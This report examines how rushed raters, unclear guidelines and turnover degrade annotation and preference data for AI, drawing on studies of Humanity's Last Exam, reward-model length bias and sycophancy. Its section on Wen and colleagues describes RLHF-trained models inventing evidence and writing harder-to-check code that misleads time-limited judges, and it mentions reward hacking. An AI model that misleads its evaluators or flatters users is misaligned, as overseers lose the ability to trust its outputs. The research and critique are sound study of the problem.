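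Any fixed time limit per item gives easy and hard items the same time. Suppose five documents need one minute each and a sixth needs 15. A limit of five minutes per document allows 30 minutes for 20 minutes of work, but the annotator still can't finish the sixth.

A daily quota lets an annotator spend the minutes she saves on easy documents on hard ones, but it also gives her a reason not to, since a hard document counts no more towards the quota than an easy one. In *Whose AI Dream?*, an Indian annotator's target rose from 30 images a day to 65, which cut the time available for each from 16 minutes to about seven in an eight-hour day. If he worked twelve hours, as people in that industry sometimes did, he had about 11 minutes. Annotators can therefore meet a higher quota by working longer, without lowering label accuracy. Comparing error rates before and after the change would then make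 the higher target look harmless.

The dog experiment took less than 45 minutes per person, including training. That is a fair test of a limit on viewing time, but it can't show what happens after months of rising quotas.

### Why slow answers are often wrong

Lim and colleagues examined CIFAR-10H, an older collection of image labels in which people sorted small pictures into categories such as frogs and trucks. Of 2,543 workers, 2,425 took longer on average over the pictures they got wrong. A manager who sees this pattern in timing records may conclude that hurrying is harmless, but these workers had no time limit.

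Hard pictures are enough to explain this. Suppose that an annotator labels 80 easy comments, spending five seconds on each and getting 97% right, and 20 hard ones, spending 20 seconds on each and getting 60% right:

| | Easy comments | Hard comments | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 77.6 | 12 | 7.0 seconds |
| Wrong | 2.4 | 8 | 16.5 seconds |

The annotator's wrong answers took more than twice as long as her right ones. The difficulty of the comments, not the extra time, caused her mistakes, and it also slowed her down. The extra time helped somewhat, because if a five-second limit reduced her to guessing on the hard comments, she would get ten of them right instead of twelve.

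Lim and colleagues suggest that limiting time on such pictures does little harm to accuracy, because people may get them wrong however long they look. That is true of the pictures that people still got wrong after a long look. But the records don't distinguish pictures that people got right only because they looked longer from pictures they would have got right after a quick look.

Lim and colleagues also used CIFAR-10H to estimate the effect of a time limit, counting every answer given after a cut-off as wrong, for cut-offs between one and five seconds. Accuracy rose quickly at first as the cut-off lengthened, then levelled off. This method is too pessimistic, because it assumes that anyone who missed the cut-off would have answered wrongly under pressure. The resulting curve depends heavily on how many people had answered by each cut-off.

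Timing records can also mislead in the other direction. People who click without reading are both fast and wrong, so on a project with many careless workers, slowing down will appear to improve accuracy. If the project also has hard items, which take longer and get more errors, the two patterns may cancel out. This could be one reason why Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between time and accuracy in their emissions study until they adjusted for people's backgrounds and attitudes. To measure the effect of a time limit, a buyer has to randomly assign different limits to similar people labeling the same items.

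### Five minutes for an expert question

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions for testing AI models, in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published it in January 2025. A wrong answer in its key lowers the score of a model that answers the question correctly, but it doesn't teach the model anything false, because the questions are used for testing rather than training.

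*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built from questions that experts submitted with answers and explanations. The organisers first tried each question on leading AI models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models failed it. About 13,000 questions reached the reviewers, who were told to spend three to five minutes on each. No timer cut them off, but they were explicitly allowed to skip checking the answer, the most important part of the review, if it would take more than five minutes.

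Spending only five minutes on each question is understandable given the volume of work. At that pace, 13,000 questions take about 1,080 hours, compared with 13,000 hours at an hour each. Five minutes is enough to see whether a question is clear and has a single short answer, but it may not be enough to get started on a long derivation in physics.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse used one of its agents and human experts for the audit. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

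The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* draws attention to the few minutes that reviewers had for each question. Ríos traces the errors to the rule that a question was accepted only if models failed it, and a hypothetical example shows how much that rule could matter. Suppose that experts submit 1,000 questions and get the answer wrong in 40 of them. The models "fail" all 40 because their answers don't match the wrong ones in the key. They also fail 160 of the other 960 because those questions are hard. The screening keeps 200 questions, 40 of which have wrong answers, so the error rate rises from 4% to 20% before reviewers see any of the questions.

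The time limit probably created few of the errors. They were already common by the review stage, the only stage that could have removed them, and the limit made that review weaker. Nobody gave a second group of reviewers an hour per question for comparison, so the share of errors that longer reviews would have caught is unknown.

Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, responded with their own check, which they had added to their paper by September 2025. Using several reviewers per question, they found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, and they estimated 15.4% for the whole exam. With only one reviewer per question, the 18% would have been about 25%, so some of the apparent errors were the reviewers' own. FutureHouse may have overcounted for the same reason. Even with an error rate of 18%, a model that answered every question in those subjects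 correctly would score only about 82%.

The makers have since issued a refined version called HLE-Diamond. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' guide to how it tests models, describes the new version as 500 questions on reasoning and 500 on knowledge, and lists the original exam among the company's legacy tests. Because the new exam is smaller, the same budget pays for two and a half times as many minutes of review per question.

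In *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a team at Alibaba tried to repair the original instead. Outside experts examined each question, answer and explanation, several AI models made eight attempts at the problem, and in-house experts made the decision. Only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed unchanged. Two separate teams of experts then proposed corrections to the faulty ones, and the in-house experts approved 1,143 revised questions. Not all of these had wrong answers, because some faults were in the wording or the explanation.

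Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. Some of that gain might be artificial, because models helped find the faults and suggest corrections, and a correction that follows the models' answers will raise their scores even if it is wrong.

Zhai and colleagues could not settle the answers to the remaining 689 questions. Some needed a kind of specialist the team didn't have, and the experts still disagreed on others. Giving the same reviewers more time would not have helped much with those.

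## What reward models learn from hurried preference raters

A rater who ranks nine answers of 300 words each needs about eleven minutes to read them at an ordinary pace, and more time to check any facts. But she can see within seconds which answer is longest, which has the neatest headings, which sounds most certain and which compliments the user. If she is in a hurry, she may rank the answers by these features.

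Hurried raters who share a shortcut will agree with one another, so the buyer may not notice it. The reward model will then learn the shortcut along with the raters' considered judgments.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious in others. Workers hired through Prolific marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. Leaving out answers in which the model refused the request, they found factual errors at these rates:

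| Hidden instruction | Answers in which workers marked a factual error | Answers in which researchers marked one |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers sounded more confident, the workers reported fewer errors and the researchers reported more. The researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind, so chance may partly explain the differences they found between kinds. They also weren't neutral judges. But chance can't explain why they found errors in a quarter of the authoritative answers when the workers found them in about one in 45.

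Hosking and colleagues paid workers 60p for each pair of answers they checked. The median worker made over £13 an hour, which meant spending less than 2 minutes 46 seconds on each pair. In that time, workers had to read both answers, check each for seven kinds of error and give each an overall score. The instructions told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but taking ten minutes per pair to do so would have cut their pay to £3.60 an hour. The researchers didn't vary the pay or the time, so we don't know how many more errors the same people would have found at a slower pace.

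In an earlier round, the researchers slipped in answers to the wrong question, and workers rated these lower more than 97% of the time, so they weren't clicking at random. But the workers also rated these answers as less factual, even though an answer to the wrong question can be true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer and let it influence their other judgments.

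A separate group of raters gave each answer only an overall score, which is closer to what a reward model learns from. Factual errors lowered these scores much less than refusals did. The answers came from 2023 models, so the error rates don't apply to current ones. But a developer who collects only overall preferences still relies on raters to notice errors and care about them.

### A slight preference for length

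In *WebGPT*, a collection of human judgments on answers to general questions, raters preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on these judgments and found a correlation of 0.72 between its scores and answer length. When they used the reward model to train a language model, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). Scores also rose, but only 2% of the gain came from higher scores for answers of the same length.

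Singhal and colleagues next replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything except length:

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target length, here 156 tokens. The score is highest when an answer is exactly that long. OpenAI models standing in for human raters preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time. Training with the real reward model achieved 58%.

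The reward model relied on length far more than the raters had, apparently because length was an easy pattern to learn. Its confidence was low on most comparisons, and those it learned to predict confidently tended to be ones in which the longer answer won. Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This eliminated the correlation with length, but the new reward model predicted the raters' choices only 52.6% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The same method worked well on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the resulting language model wrote much shorter answers and beat the standard one 57% of the time.

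One of the datasets had no human raters. Its makers instead prompted a language model to write good and bad answers and labelled them accordingly. The longer answer was "preferred" in 63.1% of pairs, and a reward model trained on them also favoured length, with a correlation of 0.67. Balancing the data reduced this only to 0.62. These experiments used a small 2023 model, but they show that a reward model can favour long answers without hurried raters, so a developer would have to look at the raters' choices themselves to detect haste.

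### Agreement with the user

A model that seeks approval by agreeing with users or flattering them is called sycophantic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' preferences published by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer they preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and the crowdworkers also tended to prefer truthful answers.

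Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to each. One explained why the user was wrong, and the other agreed as persuasively as possible. Five people judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so those who chose the agreeable reply probably did so because it sounded right, not because it flattered them. The crowdworkers had no internet access, so extra time would have let them think but not look anything up.

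The reward model used to train Claude 2 made similar mistakes. It scored the agreeable reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply scored higher 45% of the time.

Later work has made raters look less responsible for sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They then subtracted the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable:

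| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. The strongest preference for answers that agreed with invalid moral claims came from people comparing chatbots on a public website, not from hired crowdworkers, so this preference can arise without piece-rate pay. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that each project's framing of the task mattered. Visitors to Chatbot Arena may pick the answers they personally like, while Community Alignment may have encouraged people to think about values. But the datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the comparison can't isolate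 the effect of the instructions, let alone the effect of how long people took.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied when in training sycophancy appears. They tested three small open models on three sycophancy benchmarks, making nine comparisons. In all nine, the model's sycophancy score before preference training, when it had learned only from text and demonstrations, was at least 92% of its score afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

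Raters may still be partly responsible for the sycophancy. Judging by the models' internal activity, the preferred answers in all three models' preference data tended to be more sycophantic than the rejected ones. Many of the demonstrations also came from larger models that had learned from preferences, so raters' habits may have reached the three models that way too. But a developer who gave raters more time and changed nothing else would probably still get a sycophantic model.

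### Judges with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

The judges of the reading test were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. A typical passage was about 5,000 tokens long and would take around 15 minutes to read. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run tests on it. No judge saw the same question twice or knew whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF.

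| Task and source of the reward | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model specific to the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks, but judges approved their outputs 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often. With the task-specific reward model, the judges did worse than chance. They were already close to chance before RLHF, which suggests that three minutes was too short for this task.

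The judges can't have been underpaid by the standards of most annotation. Each three-minute reading judgment earned $3 if it was right and $1.50 if it was wrong, equivalent to $60 or $30 an hour. Wen and colleagues had also trained the judges and dropped those who performed badly during practice. The judges didn't put in less effort after RLHF either. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF than on those written before (558 seconds compared with 540).

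The outputs had become harder to check quickly. The reading model's arguments became more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Made-up statistics in one argument persuaded a judge that the answer was right. The programs became harder to follow, so judges relied more on running a few tests, which wrong programs often passed. One program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full collection of tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full collection, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to spot.

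### What the experiment can show about haste

Wen and colleagues did not test different time limits on the same outputs, so their experiment can't show how many of the mistakes were due to haste.

The timed judges didn't train the models either. The task-specific reward model learned from people who had no time limit and had been told to do their best, and Chatbot Arena's users chose their own pace. The programming reward used no human ratings, but it came closest to imitating a hurried rater. The researchers had noticed that judges wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the collection.

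The study also rewarded models for being correct, using the reading test's answer key and the full set of programming tests. Correctness improved, and judges' rate of accepting wrong outputs rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This supports the idea that shallow checking teaches a model to pass shallow checks, whether the checker lacks time, knowledge or good tests.

The training may have been too unusual to support broader conclusions. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that "major bugs" made the RLHF setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. They think these bugs may account for much of the result. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training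 on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead.

Wen and colleagues' summary of the training data for the reading experiment lists the question, the answer options and the argument as inputs, but not the passage. If that list is complete, the reward model could judge only whether an argument sounded right, much like a rater with no time to open the passage. The language model would have had to invent its evidence, because it couldn't read the passage either. An experiment that rewards persuasive inventions under these conditions would be a poor test of what RLHF does when the model and its raters can both see the source.

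Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments, so it is unclear whether the other two hold up. Their criticism concerns how the models learned to write misleading outputs and doesn't address how people responded to them. Capable, well-paid judges with three minutes still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers. A developer who gives raters that long for a similar task should expect many mistakes in the preference data.

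### What would change with unlimited time

More time should help most when raters rely on a surface feature, such as tone, to judge something they could check. A rater with no time to look up a medication dose may trust an answer because it sounds confident. With more time, she could find the correct dose and wouldn't need to judge by tone. But the extra time may not help if she can't use the internet or doesn't understand the sources.

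Some preferences are matters of taste and would probably remain if raters had more time. A rater may want a longer answer because it explains more. Hosking and colleagues found that people liked longer answers until repetition became a problem. A rater who shares a user's moral views may also still prefer an answer that endorses them, however long she thinks about it.

A taste can remain and still matter less. Suppose raters choose between answers A and B according to the formula that reward models use, with the difference between the two scores replaced by

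d = c × correctness + s × assertiveness.

Correctness is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise, and assertiveness is scored the same way. c and s measure how strongly correctness and assertiveness influence the raters. Suppose A is correct but cautious, and B is wrong but assertive. If hurried raters have c = 0.3 and s = 0.8, then d = 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, and only 38% of them choose the correct answer. If extra time raises c to 1.5 and leaves s at 0.8, then d = 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, and 67% choose it. The raters like assertiveness as much as before, but correctness now influences them more.

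An experiment could measure how time pressure changes what raters prefer. Researchers would write pairs of answers to questions with known answers, varying correctness separately from length, assertiveness, formatting and agreement with the user. They would randomly give raters one minute, five minutes or unlimited time to judge the same pairs, and pay everyone by the hour so that working slowly didn't reduce their pay. Half of each group would have internet access, to separate the effect of too little time from that of too little information. If length influenced raters less when they had more time, haste was partly responsible for its influence. If the influence of length stayed the same, the raters probably just liked longer answers.

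The researchers would also have to record how long each rater actually took, since a rater with unlimited time may still decide in 40 seconds. Finally, they would train a separate reward model on each group's choices, use each one to train a copy of the same language model, and check the results against the known answers. The last step matters because, as the length experiments showed, a reward model can turn a slight preference into a strong one.

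The ratings would be fairly cheap. If three raters per group judged 2,000 pairs and those without a time limit took ten minutes per pair on average, the work would take 1,600 hours, or $32,000 at $20 an hour. That is less than a tenth of the $500,000 Lambert gives for a typical smaller preference-data contract.

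## Unclear instructions and missing feedback

Even with unlimited time, a rater can give the wrong answer if nobody has told her what a good answer looks like. Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues (2017) observe in *Prototype tasks* that workers on crowdsourcing platforms have usually been blamed for poor results. But buyers write the instructions and can improve them without changing workers' pay or hours.

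### Detailed rules and a vague standard

For *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Johann Laux, Fabian Stephany and Alice Liefgreen recruited 307 people through Prolific and showed them the same 100 photographs of building entrances. The annotators had to decide whether each entrance was barrier-free for a wheelchair user, and half of the entrances were. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three sets of instructions. The vaguest set required only that a wheelchair user be able to get in without help.

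| | Full rules | Incomplete rules | Vague standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | None, but a doorstep or kerb of up to 2 cm is fine | None, but a small doorstep or kerb is fine if technically necessary | Not mentioned |
| Ramps | Easy to use, safe and fitted with a handrail | Easy to use and safe | Not mentioned |
| Accuracy | 85.6% | 76.8% | 74.9% |
| Photographs that gave annotators trouble | 14 | 16 | 18 |
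| Annotators who found the instructions very helpful | 56% | 40% | 43% |

About half of the annotators could also earn a £3 bonus if they got at least eight out of ten randomly chosen photographs right. Their accuracy averaged 80.1%, compared with 78.2% for the others, a gain of about two percentage points even though the bonus was at least two-thirds of the basic fee. The full rules added nearly 11 points over the vague standard. People who had both the full rules and the bonus reached 86.7%.

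People who took longer over each photograph were more accurate, but only if they had the full rules. Someone who doesn't know that a ramp needs a handrail won't learn it by looking at the photograph for longer. The bonus also made a statistically significant difference only for people with the full rules.

Vague instructions can also cost annotators money. At each group's average accuracy, an annotator with the full rules had about an 84% chance of getting eight out of ten right and earning the bonus, compared with about 52% for one with the vague standard.

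Most of the mistakes were on entrances with barriers. People given the vague standard recognised only 60% of these, and people given the full rules recognised 76%. On barrier-free entrances, accuracy was at least 86% whatever the instructions. A navigation app trained on such labels would tend to send wheelchair users to doors they can't get through.

Most annotators with incomplete instructions didn't notice that anything was missing. Afterwards, 265 of the 307 annotators rated their instructions clear or very clear. Only 104 had received the full rules, so at least 161 of the other 203 gave that rating to instructions that left out something they needed. Those with the vague standard reported trouble with 18 photographs on average but got 25 wrong. Annotators may therefore tell a manager that the guidelines are clear even when the guidelines have serious gaps.

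### Whether the comparison was fair

The main objection to this experiment is that the researchers decided the correct answers using the same rules they showed to one group. An annotator with the incomplete rules would reasonably call a gentle ramp without a handrail barrier-free, and the researchers would count that as a mistake. Annotators with the full rules got about nine more photographs in 100 right than those with the incomplete rules, so a dozen ramps without handrails could account for nearly all of the difference.

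Laux and colleagues offer three replies. People who had the full rules still made mistakes, so the task involved more than repeating the answer key. The researchers also don't want each annotator to interpret accessibility differently. Finally, they based the rules on German building codes, and most of the entrances were in Germany.

These are good reasons to use that answer key, but the experiment measured how well people applied a client's definition, not how well they judged what a wheelchair user could manage. To test that, wheelchair users would have to set the correct answers. The comparison is still realistic for a buyer, since clients often score annotators against definitions they haven't fully written down.

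### More words or more pictures

Longer instructions don't always help. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, had 864 people outline surgical instruments in 14,040 images. Of the annotators, 708 came from Mechanical Turk and 156 worked for four annotation companies. One group received a short description of the task, another received a longer one with counterexamples and unusual cases, and a third received the longer description with pictures.

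The extra text made no significant difference. Adding pictures reduced the odds of a severe error, in which the annotator's outline missed the instrument completely, to 0.37 times those with the short description. For example, if 20% of outlines had been severe errors with the short description, about 8.5% would have been with the pictures. The improvement was mostly on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or overlapping instruments. When annotators found an instrument, the pictures didn't help them outline it better.

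This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result for building entrances. The full rules for entrances contained decisions that nobody could have guessed, such as the one about handrails. The people outlining instruments probably knew what to do but had trouble recognising an instrument in a dark image, which is hard to explain in words.

Rädsch and colleagues also surveyed 298 professional annotators, who named poor instructions as the leading cause of problems in their work, ahead of trouble concentrating and poor-quality data. The annotators expected both longer descriptions and pictures to improve their work, but only the pictures did.

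Instructions also mattered less than who did the work. Given the same instructions, a company's annotators had 0.09 times the odds of making a severe error that Mechanical Turk workers had. The company annotators spent more hours labelling and were more likely to rely on it as their main income. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to jobs, so recruitment or training might explain the difference as much as steadier employment.

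Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, tested common advice about writing tasks. They wrote one version of a task that broke all seven of their chosen guidelines, such as giving examples and naming the tools to use, and seven other versions that each followed one guideline. None of the seven produced significantly more accurate answers than the first. However, only 15 people did each version, so a difference had to reach 32 percentage points to be significant. Even an effect three times as large as the one for building entrances would have fallen short of that.

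One guideline, to explain how the client would decide whether to accept the work, led fewer people to take the task. Wu and Quinn suspect that the length of the instructions put people off, since this version had 199 words and the others averaged about 91. Clients who give such detailed instructions may need to pay workers for the time spent reading them.

### Guessing, rejection and nobody to ask

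Annotators on open platforms often come across unclear tasks and do them anyway. For *Clarity is a Worthwhile Quality*, Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon (2017) surveyed 100 workers on the platform CrowdFlower. About half said that more than 30% of the tasks they worked on were unclear, and 27% said they completed more than half of the unclear tasks they encountered. Some used dictionaries or translation software to work out what the client wanted.

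Gadiraju and colleagues also had workers rate the clarity of 7,100 tasks from Mechanical Turk. The average was 3.77 out of 5, and clarity had no correlation with an automatic estimate of each task's complexity. This suggests that complicated tasks can be explained clearly, so difficulty doesn't justify bad instructions. But the ratings are opinions, and they may be too high because workers can't easily notice when a rule is missing.

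Feedback could reveal a rule missing from the instructions. But Wu and Quinn examined 135 real tasks on Mechanical Turk and found that 77% of the clients hadn't explained what would make them accept or reject the work. An annotator who isn't told why their work was rejected may correct the wrong thing and do worse on the next batch.

The workers Huang and colleagues surveyed complained about unexplained rejections and avoided clients who communicated badly. When they judged how reasonable and reliable a client was, clear instructions came second only to pay. One said that clients give too few examples, or only obvious ones that don't help with difficult cases. When a question confused them, 69% of the workers wanted to know its purpose. An annotator who knows that a label is for a children's forum, for example, can make a sensible decision about a violent joke that the guidelines don't mention.

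### OpenAI's summary raters in 2019 and 2020

Two OpenAI projects on summarising text show what can happen when a developer starts talking to its raters. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues bought ratings from Scale AI. Raters chose the best of four summaries of a Reddit post or news article. The researchers supplied a few lines of instructions and about 100 examples. Scale taught the task to a small group of trusted raters, then used items they agreed on to test the freelancers who did most of the work.

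Ziegler and colleagues told raters to penalise information that wasn't in the original text, but didn't mention copying. The resulting model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Yet raters preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to ones written by people 96% of the time. The researchers suggested that some raters looked for copied sentences to confirm quickly that a summary was accurate. The researchers concluded that raters had been judging something different from the quality the model was meant to learn.

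The process also made mistakes hard to catch in time. The researchers collected new ratings while the model was training, so Scale had to return them very quickly. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) describe working much more closely with raters. They first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few raters and discussed their disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. The instructions ranked the qualities of a good summary roughly by importance, with capturing the essence of the post first and matching its style last, so raters had some guidance when one summary was clearer and the other more accurate.

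New raters went through paid training. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Later they could ask questions in a shared chat room or during office hours, and researchers sometimes discussed disagreements with them by video call. The researchers also kept showing raters examples of disagreement to help them improve.

The two projects measured agreement on Reddit summaries as follows. The numbers in brackets correct for chance in the same way as kappa.

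| | 2019, choosing from four summaries | 2020, choosing from two summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% (0) | 50% (0) |
| Two researchers | 61% (0.48) | 73% (0.46) |
| Researcher and rater | 38% (0.17) | 77% (0.54) |
| Two raters | 46% (0.28) | 72% (0.44) |

After the correction, the researchers agreed with one another about as much in 2020 as in 2019, but the raters' agreement with the researchers had roughly tripled. In 2019 the raters had agreed with one another somewhat more than with the researchers, which fits the idea that they shared a different view of what makes a good summary. The sample was small enough, though, that chance could explain some of the gap.

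Feedback doesn't fully explain this, because the researchers kept only raters who passed a test of speed and agreement, and later dismissed the weakest performers. The remaining raters would have agreed with the researchers more even if they had learned nothing from the training. The 2020 figure for agreement between researchers and raters also leaves out comparisons in which either person had no preference, which raises it. That figure comes from one type of comparison, and the estimate for the whole training set was 73%, or 0.46 after correcting for chance.

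Other conditions differed too. Stiennon and colleagues paid raters by the hour and collected ratings in large batches, which left time to check them. They also had raters write down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the original post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it.

Any improvement in the model was also not due to the ratings alone. The 2020 project started from a model that had already been trained on human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had also tried this, and it cut whole-sentence copying from Reddit posts from 71% to 6%, even with the 2019 raters.

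The case therefore supports the package of changes but doesn't show which of them mattered. Hettiachchi and colleagues' face-labelling experiment came closer to isolating the effect of feedback, which raised scores by only about two points out of 100. But drawing a box around a face is an easy task to understand, and feedback probably helps more when annotators interpret the task differently.

Taking the most common answer from three raters also improved the summary ratings, increasing agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. OpenAI still usually bought only one rating per comparison, because it preferred to have more comparisons. If a developer makes that choice, the quality of each rater's judgment matters more.

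OpenAI stayed in contact with its raters in its later work on InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports a survey in which 19 raters generally said that they enjoyed the work, considered the pay fair and appreciated the researchers' help and communication. Their answers suggest that the arrangement suited both sides, but don't show that it improved the ratings.

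### Guidelines that change during a project

Good feedback often leads to new rules. In *The Grind for Good Data*, Cha, Oh and colleagues (2022) interviewed 19 people who build machine-learning datasets. Several said that annotators often report cases the guidelines don't cover, and that new rules must not conflict with finished labels. Some interviewees also revise the guidelines after they see where a trained model fails.

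Suppose a team has labelled 6,000 out of 10,000 forum comments when the client decides that joking threats are harmless. If 3% of the comments are joking threats, 180 of the finished ones now have the wrong label. To find them, someone may have to reread all 6,000, which would take 33 hours at 20 seconds each. If nobody does, the dataset will contain 180 jokes labelled "harmful" and 120 labelled "harmless", and the annotators will look inconsistent although they all followed their instructions. If the manager also forgets to update the gold questions, annotators who follow the new rule will score worse than those who still follow the old one.

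If annotators recorded which rule they used for each label, the old labels would be easy to find. *Let Guidelines Guide You*, a 2024 paper on annotation methods, explains that annotators don't normally do this, and therefore treats the link between rules and labels as lost. But recording both the rule and the label takes longer, and annotators may choose the label first and then look for a rule to justify it.

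Annotators' standards can also drift even when the guidelines stay the same. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between an early model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. A change in how often raters preferred the early model would have suggested that their criteria had shifted, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

### When strict rules do harm

Detailed guidelines make annotators agree more, which is a problem if the developer wants to know where people disagree. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) reports an experiment on hateful posts. One group of annotators said whether they personally felt that each post was hateful, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20. Another group used detailed guidelines to decide whether the posts met the criteria for hate speech, and reached 0.78. A third group, which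 had little instruction, reached 0.15.

The guidelines got people to apply a single definition, but they can also hide objections to it. Suppose 40% of the public would find a post hateful, but the guidelines class it as acceptable. Nearly every annotator will label it "not hateful", and a model trained on those labels can't learn that anyone objects.

According to *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023), strict guidelines suit a moderation system, which has to apply one policy to everyone, while looser ones suit a dataset meant to capture a range of beliefs. A practitioner interviewed by Cha and colleagues described the same trade-off. Telling annotators exactly how to label ambiguous cases makes them more consistent, but forcing one answer onto every subjective case can make the labels less valid.

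Vague guidelines are a poor way to preserve disagreement, though. Annotators who got little instruction tended to disagree about the same posts as those who gave their personal opinions, so a developer who wants to enforce a policy but writes it badly may collect opinions by accident. A developer who wants opinions should ask for them openly, choose annotators who represent the public and keep every vote.

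Strict rules can also waste expertise. Laux and colleagues suggest that medical specialists may do better with a broad standard if it lets them use their own knowledge.

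## Turnover, insecure work and the loss of experience

An annotator who has learned a client's rules takes that knowledge with her when she leaves. Critics of insecure work argue that losing experienced annotators lowers quality and, separately, that people who fear for their jobs make more mistakes while still employed. A manager could deal with the loss of experience by training newcomers better, but that would not reduce any mistakes caused by job insecurity.

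Suppose annotators are right 75% of the time in their first month and 85% of the time after that. If a vendor replaces 30% of its team every month, average accuracy is 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 85%, or 82%. If it replaces only 5%, the average is 84.5%. A huge cut in turnover therefore gains 2.5 percentage points. The gain would be larger if people took longer to learn and smaller if they had less to learn (assuming that beginners and veterans are equally likely to leave):

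| How beginners differ from experienced annotators | 30% replaced each month | 5% replaced each month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points less accurate for one month | 82.0% | 84.5% |
| 10 points less accurate for three months | 78.4% | 83.6% |
| 2 points less accurate for one month | 84.4% | 84.9% |

So the first claim depends on how much annotators learn on the job, and how slowly.

### What long-serving crowdworkers learn

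On simple image tasks, they seem to learn very little after the first hour. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analysed nine million annotations that Mechanical Turk workers had made over periods of up to nine months. Some workers described parts of images, some wrote questions and answers about them, and some checked other people's questions and answers. The researchers expected the workers to tire, or to discover the least they could get away with. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, neither happened to any great extent:

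| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
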